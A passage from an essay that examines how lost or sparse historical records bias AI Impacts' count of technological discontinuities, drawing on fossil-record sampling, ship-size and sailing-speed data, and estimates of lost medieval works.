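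A single comparison suggests a real jump in the cost of copying. In Florence in 1483, a press charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues*, while a scribe would have charged one florin for one copy, so printing was about 341 times cheaper per copy. Even if printers took thirty years to achieve this, it would be a jump of at least a century unless the cost of hand copying had previously been halving every 15 years or so, which is hard to believe. But one comparison isn't enough to establish a trend, so this jump isn't in the count. The saving also applied only to printers who could sell a thousand copies of the same text.

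### What fossils show about incomplete records

Palaeontologists face the same problem on a much larger scale, since most organisms leave no fossil and whole layers of rock are missing. In *Sampling Bias, Gradual Extinction Patterns, and Catastrophes in the Fossil Record* (1982), Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained how this can make a sudden extinction look gradual. The last fossil found of a species is almost never from its last living member, so species seem to disappear earlier than they did, and rare species seem to disappear earliest.

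Suppose three species die out on the same day. The first leaves a findable fossil every 10,000 years on average, the second every 100,000 and the third every 500,000. If the fossils are scattered randomly, these are also the average gaps between each species' last known fossil and its extinction. The third species therefore seems to vanish about 500,000 years too early and the first only about 10,000, so a sudden extinction looks gradual.

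A single fossil changed the evidence on whether dinosaurs died out before the asteroid impact. In the Hell Creek rocks of the American West, fossil hunters had long found almost no dinosaur remains in the three metres below the layer that marks the impact. Some researchers took this as a sign that dinosaurs had already died out. In 2011, Tyler Lyson and colleagues reported a horn no more than 13 centimetres below the layer. It showed that some dinosaurs lived until close to the impact, though one horn isn't enough to tell how many.

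For technology, the equivalent problem is usually that the earliest surviving evidence is late. If twenty workshops adopt a new method in the same year but their first surviving documents of it date from different decades, adoption looks gradual. This can hide a jump in a series that adds up many producers, such as book output. It matters less for a series of record performances, where one document from the best workshop is enough to show the jump, although a late document will still make the jump look later than it was.

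Missing layers cause the opposite error by making gradual growth look like a jump. If a species' shells grew steadily from 20 to 30 millimetres over a million years and erosion removed the layers from the middle 600,000 years, fossils of 22 and 28 millimetres would lie next to each other. Long gaps in technology series have the same effect.

Gaps also affect the measured speed of change. Philip Gingerich, in *Rates of Evolution* (1983), compiled 521 rates of change in the size and shape of animals, over intervals from 1.5 years to 350 million years. He used a unit called the darwin, which is growth or shrinkage by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years. Shorter intervals gave much faster rates:

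| Type of evidence | Number of rates | Typical interval | Average rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory selection experiments | 8 | 3.7 years | 58,700 |
| Species colonising new places | 104 | 170 years | 370 |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 46 | 8,200 years | 3.7 |
| Older fossils | 363 | 3.8 million years | 0.08 |

Measured rates of evolution tend to be lower over longer intervals. One explanation is that animals can change quickly for a while, then stop or change back, and a long interval averages these periods together. Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1984 that the pattern was largely an artefact. In his account, researchers overlook very small changes and don't compare animals that differ enormously, so the amount of change they measure stays within a fairly narrow range, and dividing it by a longer interval gives a lower rate. On either explanation, comparing a rate measured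 over ten years with one measured over a million is misleading.

Peter Sadler found a similar pattern in rocks. In *Sediment Accumulation Rates and the Completeness of Stratigraphic Sections* (1981), he compiled nearly 25,000 measurements of how fast sediment builds up. The rates varied by a factor of at least a hundred billion. The average rate was lower when measured over longer time spans, because longer spans contain more and longer pauses in sediment buildup.

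A technology record can't fall, but it can stall, and a long gap in the data can average a fast rise with a stall. Egyptians raised the height record by 84 metres in about a century, or 84 centimetres a year. If we knew only about the Pyramid of Djoser and Lincoln Cathedral, the same rise would be spread over almost 4,000 years, at about 2 centimetres a year. This would hide the Egyptians' rapid progress. It would also lower the previous rate used to judge records after Lincoln, making later progress look more sudden.

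In *Identification of the Mode of Evolution in Incomplete Carbonate Successions*, Hohmann and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether the total amount of missing time or its distribution matters more. They modelled how limestone platforms grew under two sea-level histories, which determined when layers formed and when there were gaps. They then simulated species whose traits stayed roughly constant, drifted at random or changed steadily in one direction, and compared the true history of each trait with the record preserved at different places on the platform.

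The length of the longest gap distorted the histories more than the total share of missing time did. Steady change in one direction was distorted most, because a long gap could make it look like a sudden burst, while traits that stayed constant still looked constant. A record with many short, regular gaps could preserve the course of evolution fairly well even if much of the time was missing. The study covered only evolution as recorded in one kind of rock, and it didn't simulate a jump followed by a stall, but the formula for technological jumps leads to a similar conclusion.

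Suppose two technology series each cover 200 years and lack data for half of them. The first alternates ten documented years with ten missing years, while the second has a single gap of a hundred years. A 40-year jump followed by a 40-year stall will still measure at least 30 years in the first series, because the next data point is never more than about ten years away. In the second series, the jump and stall can both fall within the gap and go undetected. The long gap can also produce a much larger false jump. The 348 undocumented years in the series for Atlantic messages are therefore a more serious weakness than the same number of years scattered between later records would be.

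## What do the gaps do to the estimated frequency of jumps?

A gap in one series can create a false jump or hide a real one, and both errors carry over into any rate that combines many series. AI Impacts publishes four rates for large robust discontinuities, each with a different denominator, so a single missing record can change one rate but not another.

| Rate of large robust discontinuities | All trends | Trends with at least one |
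|---|---|---|
| Share of trends that had one | 32% | 100% (by definition) |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

The Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, for example, both produced large robust discontinuities in the speed of a short message. If every account of the 1858 cable had disappeared, this trend would have one such jump instead of two, and its rate per year would halve. The share of trends with a jump would stay at 32%, because the message trend would still have one. The share of progress that came from jumps would hardly change either. The 1858 cable raised the record from about 14 to 455 knots and the 1866 cable raised it to about 35,000, so the later jump would include the earlier gain. Grace notes that the first jump is almost invisible on a graph that includes both.

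### The share of trends

The 32% figure is 12 trends out of 38. Counting technologies that stagnated without anyone compiling their figures would lower it. But lost early records tend to make the measured share too low, because they leave less history in which to find a jump. If a trend has a 0.1% chance of a jump each year, a 100-year record has about a 10% chance of containing one and a 1,000-year record has a 63% chance. Whether a trend shows a jump may therefore depend partly on how far back its records go.

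The 12 trends also overlap. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, because the team tracked structure height in several ways and the three trends are identical that far back. If the pyramid were a false jump, the share would fall to 9 out of 38, or 24%. That is unlikely, for the reasons given earlier, but it shows that one error in an old record can change the rate a lot. Adding the forgotten superconductor of January 1987 would remove only one of the 12 trends and lower the share to 29%.

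Grouping the trends by area of technology also changes the figure. The 12 trends belong to 9 of the 21 areas in the study, so 43% of areas had a large robust discontinuity.

### The rate per year

The team got the 0.1% by dividing the number of jumps in each trend by the trend's length in years, then averaging the results across the trends where this seemed reasonable. A trend that covers a century has the same weight as one that covers ten millennia.

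The same page gives a rate of about 0.02% a year "across all years of any metric". This figure pools the years, so long trends dominate it. AI Impacts warns that the rate depends heavily on how often the data include thousands of poorly documented years at the start.

Two of the trends show how much the estimate depends on whether rates are averaged or years are pooled. The record for superconducting temperature has one large robust discontinuity in the 82 years from 1911 to 1993, or about 1.2% a year. The record for the tallest structure has one in about 12,000 years, or 0.008% a year. The average of the two rates is about 0.6%. Pooling the years gives 2 / 12,082, or about 0.02%, which is almost 40 times lower because nearly all the pooled years come from the structure record.

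The height record has only three known values before the Pyramid of Djoser, spread over 6,000 years. The first two can't count as jumps under the team's rules, so this period adds 6,000 years to the denominator but could have added at most one jump to the total. Pooling would be reasonable if the early millennia were well documented.

We can't compare the 0.02% directly with the 0.1% because the page doesn't specify which class of discontinuity the 0.02% covers. If it covers all 88 discontinuities, the trends must add up to about 440,000 years, and if it covers only the 14 large robust ones, about 70,000. The altitude series starts around 350,000 BC, with an object that reached 25 metres, and the other trends seem to add roughly 55,000 years. If the team counted the altitude series in full, the total is much closer to 440,000 years, so the 0.02% most likely covers all 88.

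In that case, more than four fifths of the years come from one series, and in nearly all of them nobody was measuring altitude. Leaving the series out would remove only six discontinuities but raise the pooled rate to about 0.15%.

Gaps in the middle of a series have a similar effect. The message trend has two large robust discontinuities between 1493 and 1929, a rate of 0.46% a year. The team couldn't assess the 348 years before 1841, and counting only the remaining 88 years gives 2.3% a year, five times as much. The lower figure is accurate only if the undocumented years had no jumps, and the higher one only if jumps were as frequent in those years as in the documented ones. Neither assumption is safe here, because steamships and telegraphs made the later period unusual.

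The choice of rate greatly affects a forecast. Over ten years, a rate of 0.02% a year gives a 0.2% chance of a jump, 0.1% gives about 1%, and 1% gives almost 10%.

### The shares of data points and of progress

The 1.4% depends on how diligently people measured. The explosives series has only five values before the first nuclear weapons, so they make up one data point in six, or 17%. If historians found figures for ten more ordinary explosives, the share would fall to one in 16, or 6%, although nothing about the bomb would have changed. The air speed record had sixty entries before the Fairey Delta 2, so a large jump there would have been less than 2% of the data points.

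Losing records at random tends to raise this rate, because the series loses data points but usually keeps its jumps. If the record that made a jump is lost, the next surviving record usually includes its gain. However, a jump followed by a long stall can disappear altogether, and a series can become too sparse to pass the robustness test.

The share of progress is less sensitive to missing records, because it depends only on the size of the jump and on the first and last values. For example, the longest known bridge span grew from 32 metres in 27 BC to 1,991 metres in 1998, and the George Washington Bridge contributed 503 metres of this, or 26%. Finding ten more bridges from the nineteenth century would not change that share. Only a bridge built before 1931 with a span longer than the previous record of 564 metres would reduce it.

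However, this share depends on the scale and on where the series stops. On a logarithmic scale, the George Washington Bridge contributed only 15% of the progress in bridge spans. The explosives series ends with the first nuclear weapons, which were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT by weight. The best earlier explosive was less than twice as effective as TNT, so almost 100% of the progress in that series comes from one jump. If the 14% is a simple average over the trends, explosives alone contribute about three percentage points of it. Later nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight, so the first ones would account for a much smaller share of the progress if the series continued into the 1960s.

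### What the robustness test removes

Of the 88 discontinuities, 68 (77%) fail the robustness test, including 25 of the 39 large ones (64%). This gives a rough idea of how much of the count depends on unclear trends.

Applying the test reduces the average number of large discontinuities per trend from 1.0 to 0.4. But it reduces the number of trends with at least one large discontinuity only from 15 to 12, or from 39% to 32%, because most of the doubtful jumps are in trends that also have a convincing one. The three trends that drop out are book production, light intensity and the height of the tallest building.

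A jump that fails the test may still be real. About 13 of the 25 large discontinuities that fail come from series that were short, sparse or very old at that point. One is the Chakzam Bridge of 1430, which appears 2,230 years ahead of a trend based on four earlier data points. Bridges missing from the record could easily explain that result, but the bridge could also have been a real leap, and the data are too thin to tell which.

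Another nine are structures that set a record after a long period with little progress. Rouen Cathedral, for example, was less than 4 metres taller than the previous record holder when it took the record in 1876, but this counts as 307 years of progress because the record had risen so slowly. People knew how tall these buildings were, so the jumps are small but real, and missing data does not explain why they look so large. The other three come from the estimates of book production.

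The Eiffel Tower raised the height record from 169 to 300 metres, and nobody doubts either figure, but its jump is robust in only one of two trends. In the trend for the tallest structures ever built, its jump of almost 10,000 years fails the robustness test because there had been so little recent progress to compare it with. In the trend for structures still standing, where the record had been rising recently, its 54-year jump passes. A real jump can therefore fail the test, which measures how well a researcher could have extrapolated the trend.

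In the other direction, the 88 already exclude some suspicious cases, such as the two early cotton gins.

### How the totals have changed

The count of jumps has grown considerably since the project began. In January 2015, Grace (2015) reported a couple of very large jumps, a couple of smaller ones and many suggestions the team had not yet investigated. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* names nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors as the two large jumps in an early version of the list.

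A later edition listed 68 discontinuities, 37 of them large. The April 2020 edition lists 88, 39 of them large, and AI Impacts (2015) kept those totals when it updated its wiki version in March 2021. From the edition with 68 to the current one, the number of large discontinuities rose by 5% and the number of moderate ones by 58%, from 31 to 49. The number of trends with any discontinuity rose from 17 to 20, and the number with a large one from 13 to 15.

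Small discontinuities are easy to add by examining more trends or measuring the same ships in another way, so the total of 88 is weak evidence of how often technology jumps. The number of large ones seems more stable, at least over these two editions. The figures also have minor inconsistencies. AI Impacts lists six discontinuities in naval ship displacement, while Grace mentions eight. She also refers to both 37 and 38 trends, though 12 is 32% of either.

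Grace came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had expected. At first, few suggestions were promising and many suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, so she concluded there probably weren't many to find. Later the team received better suggestions and came across discontinuities where it wasn't specifically looking. She now thinks the early difficulty mostly showed that the search wasn't very effective. The team also used a more systematic method, which turned up cases that don't look remarkable on a graph, and she is less sure how much those matter.

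### Why do most jumps come after 1800?

Most of the discontinuities in the study happened after 1800. Of the 15 events that produced a robust discontinuity, only the Pyramid of Djoser came earlier. Grace offers two possible explanations. Recent data are much better, and the team doesn't count a jump when it lacks the data to be confident. Progress has also sped up in the last couple of centuries, which may have produced more jumps.

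Comparing the count before and after the robustness test gives some idea of how much the quality of the data contributes:

| | Before 1800 | After 1800 | Share after 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 23 | 65 | 74% |
| Large | 16 | 23 | 59% |
| Large and robust | 3 | 11 | 79% |

The test removes 13 of the 16 large discontinuities before 1800 but only 12 of the 23 after. The three that remain from before 1800 are all the Pyramid of Djoser, in three different trends. Poor early data therefore strengthens the concentration after 1800 but doesn't create it. Even without the test, more than half of the large discontinuities fall in the last two centuries, although the records go back thousands of years.

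But the early rate is low partly because those early records contain too few data points to show many jumps. A series with one value every thousand years can show at most one jump per thousand years, no matter how often builders or gunsmiths made one.

Faster progress has two opposite effects. It produces more new records, and so more chances for a jump. But the team measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so faster progress also makes each jump harder to achieve:

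| Earlier growth per year | Improvement needed for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (cotton gins before 1747) | 5% |
| 4% (cotton gins after 1747) | 50-fold |
| 33% (electronic computation) | More than 2 trillion-fold |

A sudden tenfold improvement would be about 4,600 years ahead of the slowest of these trends but only 8 years ahead of the fastest, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. Measuring jumps in years ahead of trend therefore makes them harder to find in recent, fast-moving technologies, so the concentration of jumps after 1800 is harder to dismiss as an effect of the method.

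If better records or faster progress kept producing more jumps, we might expect the number to keep rising after 1800. Grace sees no obvious increase, and the dates of the robust events support her:

| Period | Events with a robust discontinuity |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 0 |
| 1850–1899 | 5 |
| 1900–1949 | 4 |
| 1950–1999 | 4 |
| 2000 onwards | 1 |

Seven of the nine jumps since 1900 happened by 1960. The last three of these were the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, and the first intercontinental missile and pellets that a rocket launched into space, both in 1957. The other two were the yttrium superconductor of 1987 and the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper that Grace dates to 2009.

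This isn't enough to conclude that technological progress has become smoother. If each of nine events were equally likely to fall in the six decades before 1960 or the six after it, at least seven would fall before 1960 about 9% of the time. Some of the series also end early, with the naval ship series ending in 1876, the figures for messages in 1929, and the explosives series in 1945. These areas produced five of the 15 robust events, and the study couldn't have found another in them after 1960.

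Both of Grace's explanations probably contribute, but we can't tell from the data how much each does. A rate based on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries is still a better guide to modern technology than one that includes the Stone Age, because its denominator contains fewer years in which nobody could have found a jump.

### Does the overall bias go up or down?

False jumps raise the count and missed jumps lower it, so we can't tell whether the 32% is too high or too low without knowing how common each error is. We can see how much this matters with a short calculation like the one doctors use to correct for an unreliable test.

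Let p be the true share of trends with a large jump. Suppose the method detects a share s of the trends that really have one, and wrongly finds one in a share f of the trends that don't. The observed share, q, is then made up of correct detections and false ones:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This works as long as the method is more likely to find a jump where there is one than where there isn't, so that s is larger than f. The observed share is 12/38, or about 0.316. If the method detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the true share is:

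p = (0.316 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 17%

In that case, about six of the 38 trends really had a large jump, and about half of the 12 that AI researchers might cite as examples are false. If the method detects only 60% of real cases but wrongly flags just 5% of the others, the result is very different:

p = (0.316 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05) ≈ 48%

In this history, about 18 trends had a large jump. The method found 11 of them, missed seven and added one false case, which gives the same 12 trends as the other history.

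The values of s and f are illustrative, and so are the others in this table:

| | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 90% | 31% | 27% | 17% | 3% |
| s = 75% | 38% | 33% | 21% | 4% |
| s = 60% | 48% | 43% | 29% | 5% |

The implied true share falls quickly as the false-positive rate, f, rises. If f were about 32%, false positives alone would account for all 12 trends. False positives and missed cases cancel out when f is about 0.46 times the share of real cases that the method misses. For example, if the method misses 20% of real cases, a false-positive rate of about 9% leaves the estimate at 32%.

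The robustness test lowers f by rejecting jumps in unclear trends, but it also lowers s by rejecting real jumps in poorly documented periods. Since the team applied a strict test, the lower-left part of the table seems more plausible to me than the right-hand side, which would put the true share somewhat above 32%. This is a guess about the test, and there is no independent list of real jumps to check it against.

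The formula also treats every trend alike and assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a method will detect more jumps in the Blue Riband years than in the sixteenth century, and an error about one pyramid would affect three trends. Most importantly, the result applies only to these 38 trends, which the team chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and correcting s and f does not adjust for that choice.

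### A survey that didn't look for jumps

Nuño Sempere's survey of 50 technologies addresses the choice of trends by using a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. The list includes aviation, transistors, candles, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He mostly read the Wikipedia entry for each and used his own judgement. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

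Since Sempere didn't need a series of figures, he could include technologies that nobody had measured. This avoids the problem of sparse data but relies on popular accounts, which tend to favour dramatic inventions. Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. He guessed that a third of the big discontinuities would prove large and robust under closer study, which would make 4 out of 50, or 8%. But he thought that the robustness test excludes real jumps that are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

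His results show the same concentration in recent times. The earliest big discontinuity he found was printing, in 1450, and the next was the petroleum industry, in 1850. His results also show how much a yearly rate depends on the starting date. On average, a technology's first big discontinuity came 1,055 years after its first mention, which suggests a rate of about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and started counting in 1750 or when the technology began, whichever was later, the average wait fell to 88 years, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year.

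A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two studies measure different stages of the same selection process. The team started with technologies that someone had suggested, did some quick research to pick the strongest candidates, and then collected data. Of those candidates, 32% turned out to have a large robust discontinuity. Sempere's brief reading corresponds to the earlier stage, when strong candidates are picked. Multiplying Sempere's 24% by the team's 32% gives about 8% of technologies, which matches Sempere's guess.

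The reply also pointed out that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones, and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. He found medium-sized discontinuities in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrower ones, so the objection may apply to discontinuities of that size.

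The two studies overlap on eight technologies, almost all of which Sempere had listed as plausible big discontinuities. The team had found large, robust discontinuities in three of them. Sempere took this as a sign that his estimate was roughly right, but three out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 10% to about 75%.

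## Can the missing record be reconstructed or corrected?

Eight technologies are too few to show how many jumps are false and how many are missing. Researchers can sometimes learn more by recovering part of the record. A related series may limit what the missing one could have contained, or the figures may survive in an archive that nobody has used for this purpose. Where neither is possible, researchers can estimate how much of the record has disappeared or measure how badly their method performs when data are missing.

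### Using warships to judge the *Great Eastern*

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses Royal Navy warships in place of the missing history of the world's largest ships. The figures come from a list by Wikipedia contributors, which the team spot-checked but did not vet thoroughly. Ship size is given in an old form of tonnage that depends only on a ship's length and width.

Between 1637 and 1855, the naval record rose from 1,522 to 3,853 tons, or about 0.43% a year. The passenger ship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, comes to 22,990 tons:

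D = ln(22,990 / 3,853) / 0.00426 − 3 ≈ 416 years

This matches AI Impacts' result, but it compares a passenger ship with warships. Civilian ships might have been growing much faster, which would make the *Great Eastern* less surprising.

But the record for all ships was never below the naval record, and in 1855 the largest ship that AI Impacts knows of, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4% larger than the largest warship. Even if the two records were equal in 1637, the overall record therefore grew by at most 0.44% a year, and the *Great Eastern* was at least 392 years ahead of trend.

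Finding a large merchant ship from the 1600s would make the *Great Eastern*'s jump larger. If a 2,000-ton ship had existed in 1637, the record would have grown by 0.32% a year up to 1855, and the *Great Eastern* would have been almost 550 years ahead of the trend.

The same reasoning works from any starting date, but a later start gives a smaller jump because warships grew faster in the nineteenth century:

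| Start of the trend | Largest warship then | Fastest possible growth of the overall record | Smallest possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 | 1,522 tons | 0.44% a year | 392 years |
| 1804 | 2,530 tons | 0.90% a year | 192 years |
| 1839 | 3,104 tons | 1.58% a year | 108 years |

These figures depend on the *Persia* having been the largest ship built until then. The American clipper *Great Republic*, launched in 1853, was 334 feet long and 53 feet wide, which comes to about 4,500 tons. Its owners rebuilt it smaller before its first voyage. Counting it at its original size reduces the 392 years to about 318.

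The shape of the trend matters much more. In the hyperbola that fits the naval data, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted size becomes infinite. A ship built in 1858 can therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend. The *Great Eastern* is almost that far ahead, and a ship a thousand times larger would have been less than a month further ahead.

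We can therefore learn from the 11 years how close the curve was to infinity, but almost nothing about the ship. Using displacement (a ship's weight) makes little difference, since the *Great Eastern* is then 407 years ahead of the exponential trend. AI Impacts doesn't know why ship size would have followed a hyperbola, and the trend soon departed from one. The Royal Navy's record in 1876 was 8,946 tons.

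Nuño Sempere independently collected data on passenger ships. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the *Great Eastern* 41 years ahead in length, measured by the time until another ship surpassed it in 1899. AI Impacts' figure is the time that earlier growth would have needed to reach the same size. The two are compatible because ships grew much faster after 1858 than before. According to the sources AI Impacts quotes, another ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage in 1901. Going from the *Persia*'s size to the *Great Eastern*'s in the 46 years to 1901 would have taken growth of about 3.8% a year, almost nine times the earlier rate.

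Sempere left out ancient ships because their sizes are poorly recorded. He mentions the *Thalamegos*, an Egyptian vessel from about 200 BC that was supposedly 115 metres long, and says no European ship surpassed it before the *Great Eastern*. The *Persia*, at 398 feet (121 metres), seems to have surpassed it slightly earlier. Including the *Thalamegos* would make the earlier trend in length almost flat for two thousand years, and so make the jump larger.

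This approach needs a well-recorded group within a larger one, and a date when the two records nearly meet. It can confirm a jump but can't rule one out, because it sets an upper limit on how fast the earlier trend could have risen but no lower limit. It doesn't work for early cotton gins because no group of them has a complete record.

### Sailing speeds from ships' logs

Economic historians long believed that sailing ships hardly improved between the sixteenth century and the arrival of iron steamships, though few had measured the ships directly. In 1968, Douglass North studied what merchants paid to send freight across the Atlantic, and attributed falling prices to larger markets, less piracy and quicker turnarounds in port. He thought better ships had contributed almost nothing. Knick Harley later argued that even the fall in prices mostly reflected tighter packing of cotton bales.

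A climate project then created a much denser record by accident when it digitised more than 280,000 daily entries from ships' logbooks to reconstruct the weather at sea between 1750 and 1850. The entries give each ship's position and describe the wind, so Kelly and Ó Gráda (2017) could calculate how far a ship travelled in a day and compare ships in similar winds. Their paper, *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830*, uses about 12,000 observations from the English East India Company and 20,000 from the Royal Navy.

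Between 1750 and 1829, the average speed of the company's ships rose from 3.4 to 4.4 knots in a moderate breeze and from 4.5 to 5.9 knots in a fresh one. It barely changed in gentle winds. Sailing technology had therefore improved, at least for these ships, contrary to the belief that it had stood still.

It is much less clear whether there was also a jump. In the 1780s, British owners began covering hulls with copper, which kept off weeds and barnacles. Kelly and Ó Gráda have published several accounts of what happened next, all using the same logbook project. The first, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2014), was an earlier version of the 2017 paper. In 2018 they followed the 2017 paper with a journal article, *Speed under sail during the early industrial revolution (c. 1750-1830)*, and a short summary for general readers, *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution*.

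| Version | Increase in speed | Effect of copper in the 1780s |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 paper | One third in a moderate breeze, 1780 to 1830 | About a third of the increase |
| 2017 paper | Nearly a third in moderate to strong winds, 1750 to 1829 | No sudden jump |
| 2018 article | Considerable after the 1770s | Drove the increase at first |
| 2018 summary | About half, 1750 to 1830 | A jump |

The versions also differ on light winds. The 2014 version reports a larger increase at lower wind speeds, while the 2017 version reports no increase there and uses this as evidence against copper, since a smoother hull should help most when the wind is weak.

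The statistical method may explain some of the disagreement. The 2017 regressions assume that speed changed by the same amount every year, so they could not have shown a jump. The paper also includes smoothed graphs, but smoothing tends to make a jump look gradual. The 2018 summary uses a random forest, which doesn't assume a straight line. Tens of thousands of observations were enough to show that ships got faster, but not to determine how suddenly.

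Other studies suggest that copper sheathing had a substantial effect. *Ship speeds during the Industrial Revolution* (Solar and Hens, 2016) estimates that it made East India Company ships about 11% faster. Sheathing also removed the need to stop near the Cape of Good Hope, which shortened voyages further, so the size of any jump depends on whether we measure speed or total travel time. *Copper sheathing and the British slave trade* (Rönnbäck and Solar, 2014) finds that slave ships became about a sixth faster.

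How large a jump this would be depends on the earlier rate of progress. Suppose copper made ships 11% faster over ten years. Dutch East India Company voyages became only about 10% shorter in two centuries, which is an increase in speed of about 0.05% a year. At that rate:

D = ln(1.11) / 0.00053 − 10 ≈ 190 years

If speeds had instead been rising steadily by a third every 80 years, or about 0.36% a year, the jump would be only 19 years. That rate is too high for the period before copper if copper caused part of the rise. The logbooks provide little evidence about the right rate because they begin in 1750, only about three decades before copper became common.

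The logs have other weaknesses. Sailors estimated longitude from their speed and direction, so the distances contain errors. The wind speeds come from phrases such as "gentle trade wind", which the climate researchers converted to numbers. For Dutch ships, the conversion seems to have failed, since in 9% of the observations the ship is sailing faster than the wind.

Partly for this reason, the Dutch results are disputed. The 2017 paper finds that Dutch naval ships became faster while the Dutch East India Company's did not, but the 2018 article describes Dutch speeds as stagnant. *An Analysis of the Reasons behind the Increase in Speed* (Schwindinger 2018) uses the same database and refers to a general increase for both countries. *Why were Dutch East Indiamen so slow?* (Solar and de Zwart 2017) suggests that Dutch company ships lagged because builders had to design them for shallow waterways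 at home and were slow to adopt copper.

The logs also came from unusual ships, those of the navy and the East India Company, which cared little about cost. North and Harley, by contrast, studied merchants who competed on price and had reason to use cheaper, slower ships. Kelly and Ó Gráda accept that the earlier findings may hold for Atlantic freight. Records from more ordinary trades still show improvement. Bogart, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Speedier delivery*, compared thousands of coastal journeys from the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries and found higher speeds in the nineteenth. Solar, Dunn and Kane (2023), in *Shipping in the London coal trade, 1700‒1860*, studied over 40,000 voyages and found that output per sailor grew quickly but irregularly.

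Archives like these could fill part of the gap in AI Impacts' Atlantic series, which has no measured jumps between 1493 and 1841. The 2017 paper by Kelly and Ó Gráda includes more than 1,000 crossings by British mail ships between Falmouth and New York from 1755 to 1825. Average crossing times fell by about a day per decade. American packet ships then began sailing between New York and Liverpool in 1819, and in the 1820s they averaged 24 days in the faster direction and 38 in the slower.

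By 1819, the trend for the British ships had reached about 26 days in the faster direction and 53 in the slower. At their earlier rate of improvement, they would have needed about 30 more years to match the American times in the faster direction and more than 150 in the slower. This may be a real jump in an undocumented part of the series, but the times are averages rather than records, and some other ship may already have crossed faster. Kelly and Ó Gráda also attribute part of the difference to better crews and to captains who owned a share of the ship, so technology doesn't account for all of it.

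### Estimating how much has disappeared

Ecologists can estimate how many species a survey missed from how often it recorded each species it found. If it recorded many species only once, it probably missed a lot of others. The same reasoning applies to old books, with surviving copies in place of sightings.

A common version is the Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao. Write f₁ for the number of works that survive in exactly one copy and f₂ for the number that survive in exactly two:

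Estimated number of lost works = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose 50 works survive, of which 20 exist in one copy and 10 in two copies. The estimate is 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 lost works, which makes the estimated original total 70.

The formula is exact, on average, if copies survive at random and every work has the same expected number of surviving copies. For example, if 100 works have an average of one surviving copy each, we expect about 37 to have none, 37 to have one and 18 to have two. The formula estimates that 37² / (2 × 18), or about 38, have none, which differs from 37 only because of rounding.

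When some works were much rarer than others, the formula underestimates how many were lost. Suppose 100 popular works have an average of two surviving copies each and 100 obscure ones have an average of 0.2. About 95 of the 200 would be lost, but the formula would give only 33, because most of the obscure works leave no copies to count. The result is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten books*, applied this approach to medieval stories of heroes and knights in six European languages. They counted 799 surviving works and estimated that there had originally been about 1,170, so roughly 68% survive. Only about 9% of individual manuscripts survive. The estimated share of surviving works was about 39% for English but 81% for Irish.

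Copies don't always disappear independently, which makes such estimates uncertain. If a monastery owned the only copies of a dozen stories, one fire could destroy them all without changing the number of stories that survive in one or two copies. Collectors also preserved works they admired. Because the formula estimates minimum losses, the 68% survival rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

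Machines present a harder problem because so few survive. The Antikythera mechanism is the only known example of its kind, so f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0, and the formula requires dividing by zero. An adjusted version, f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), avoids this but gives an estimate of zero lost designs. Zero is a valid minimum, but it isn't useful, since hardly anyone would believe that there were no related designs.

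Even a good estimate would give only the number of lost machines. To calculate a jump, we also need to know how well a lost machine performed and when it was built. If 20 of 70 designs are missing and performance had no effect on survival, there is a 29% chance that the best design is among them. That could justify less confidence in a record, but we still wouldn't know how much better the lost machine was. The assumption about survival is also doubtful, since people may have taken special care of their best machines or used them until they wore out.

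### Testing the method by deleting data

A researcher can also leave the old record as it is and find out how often the method goes wrong on records like it. This requires a newer series with so much data that its jumps are reasonably certain. The test would work as follows:

1. List the jumps in the full series.
2. Delete points until the gaps resemble those in an older record.
3. Recalculate the jumps under the same rules, including AI Impacts' rule against judging a point with fewer than two earlier ones. Someone who hasn't seen the full series should then judge which jumps are robust.
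4. Repeat with many different deletions and many different series.

The detection rate can be estimated as the share of series with a real jump that still show it, and the false-positive rate as the share of series without a real jump that acquire an apparent one. These estimates can then replace the invented values in the correction formula used earlier.

The naval ship series is long enough for a small trial. It has 25 record ships between 1637 and 1876. If we treat growth as exponential throughout, 8 of the 23 ships that we can judge are discontinuities, and the largest is the iron-hulled *Warrior*, at 77 years. None is large. (AI Impacts treats the period up to 1804 as linear, which adds three small jumps.) Keeping only every fifth ship gives five possible series, each with three ships to judge:

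| Ships kept | Size of jumps, in order |
|---|---|
| 1st, 6th, 11th, 16th, 21st | 29, 12 and 127 years |
| 2nd, 7th, 12th, 17th, 22nd | 48, 32 and 159 years |
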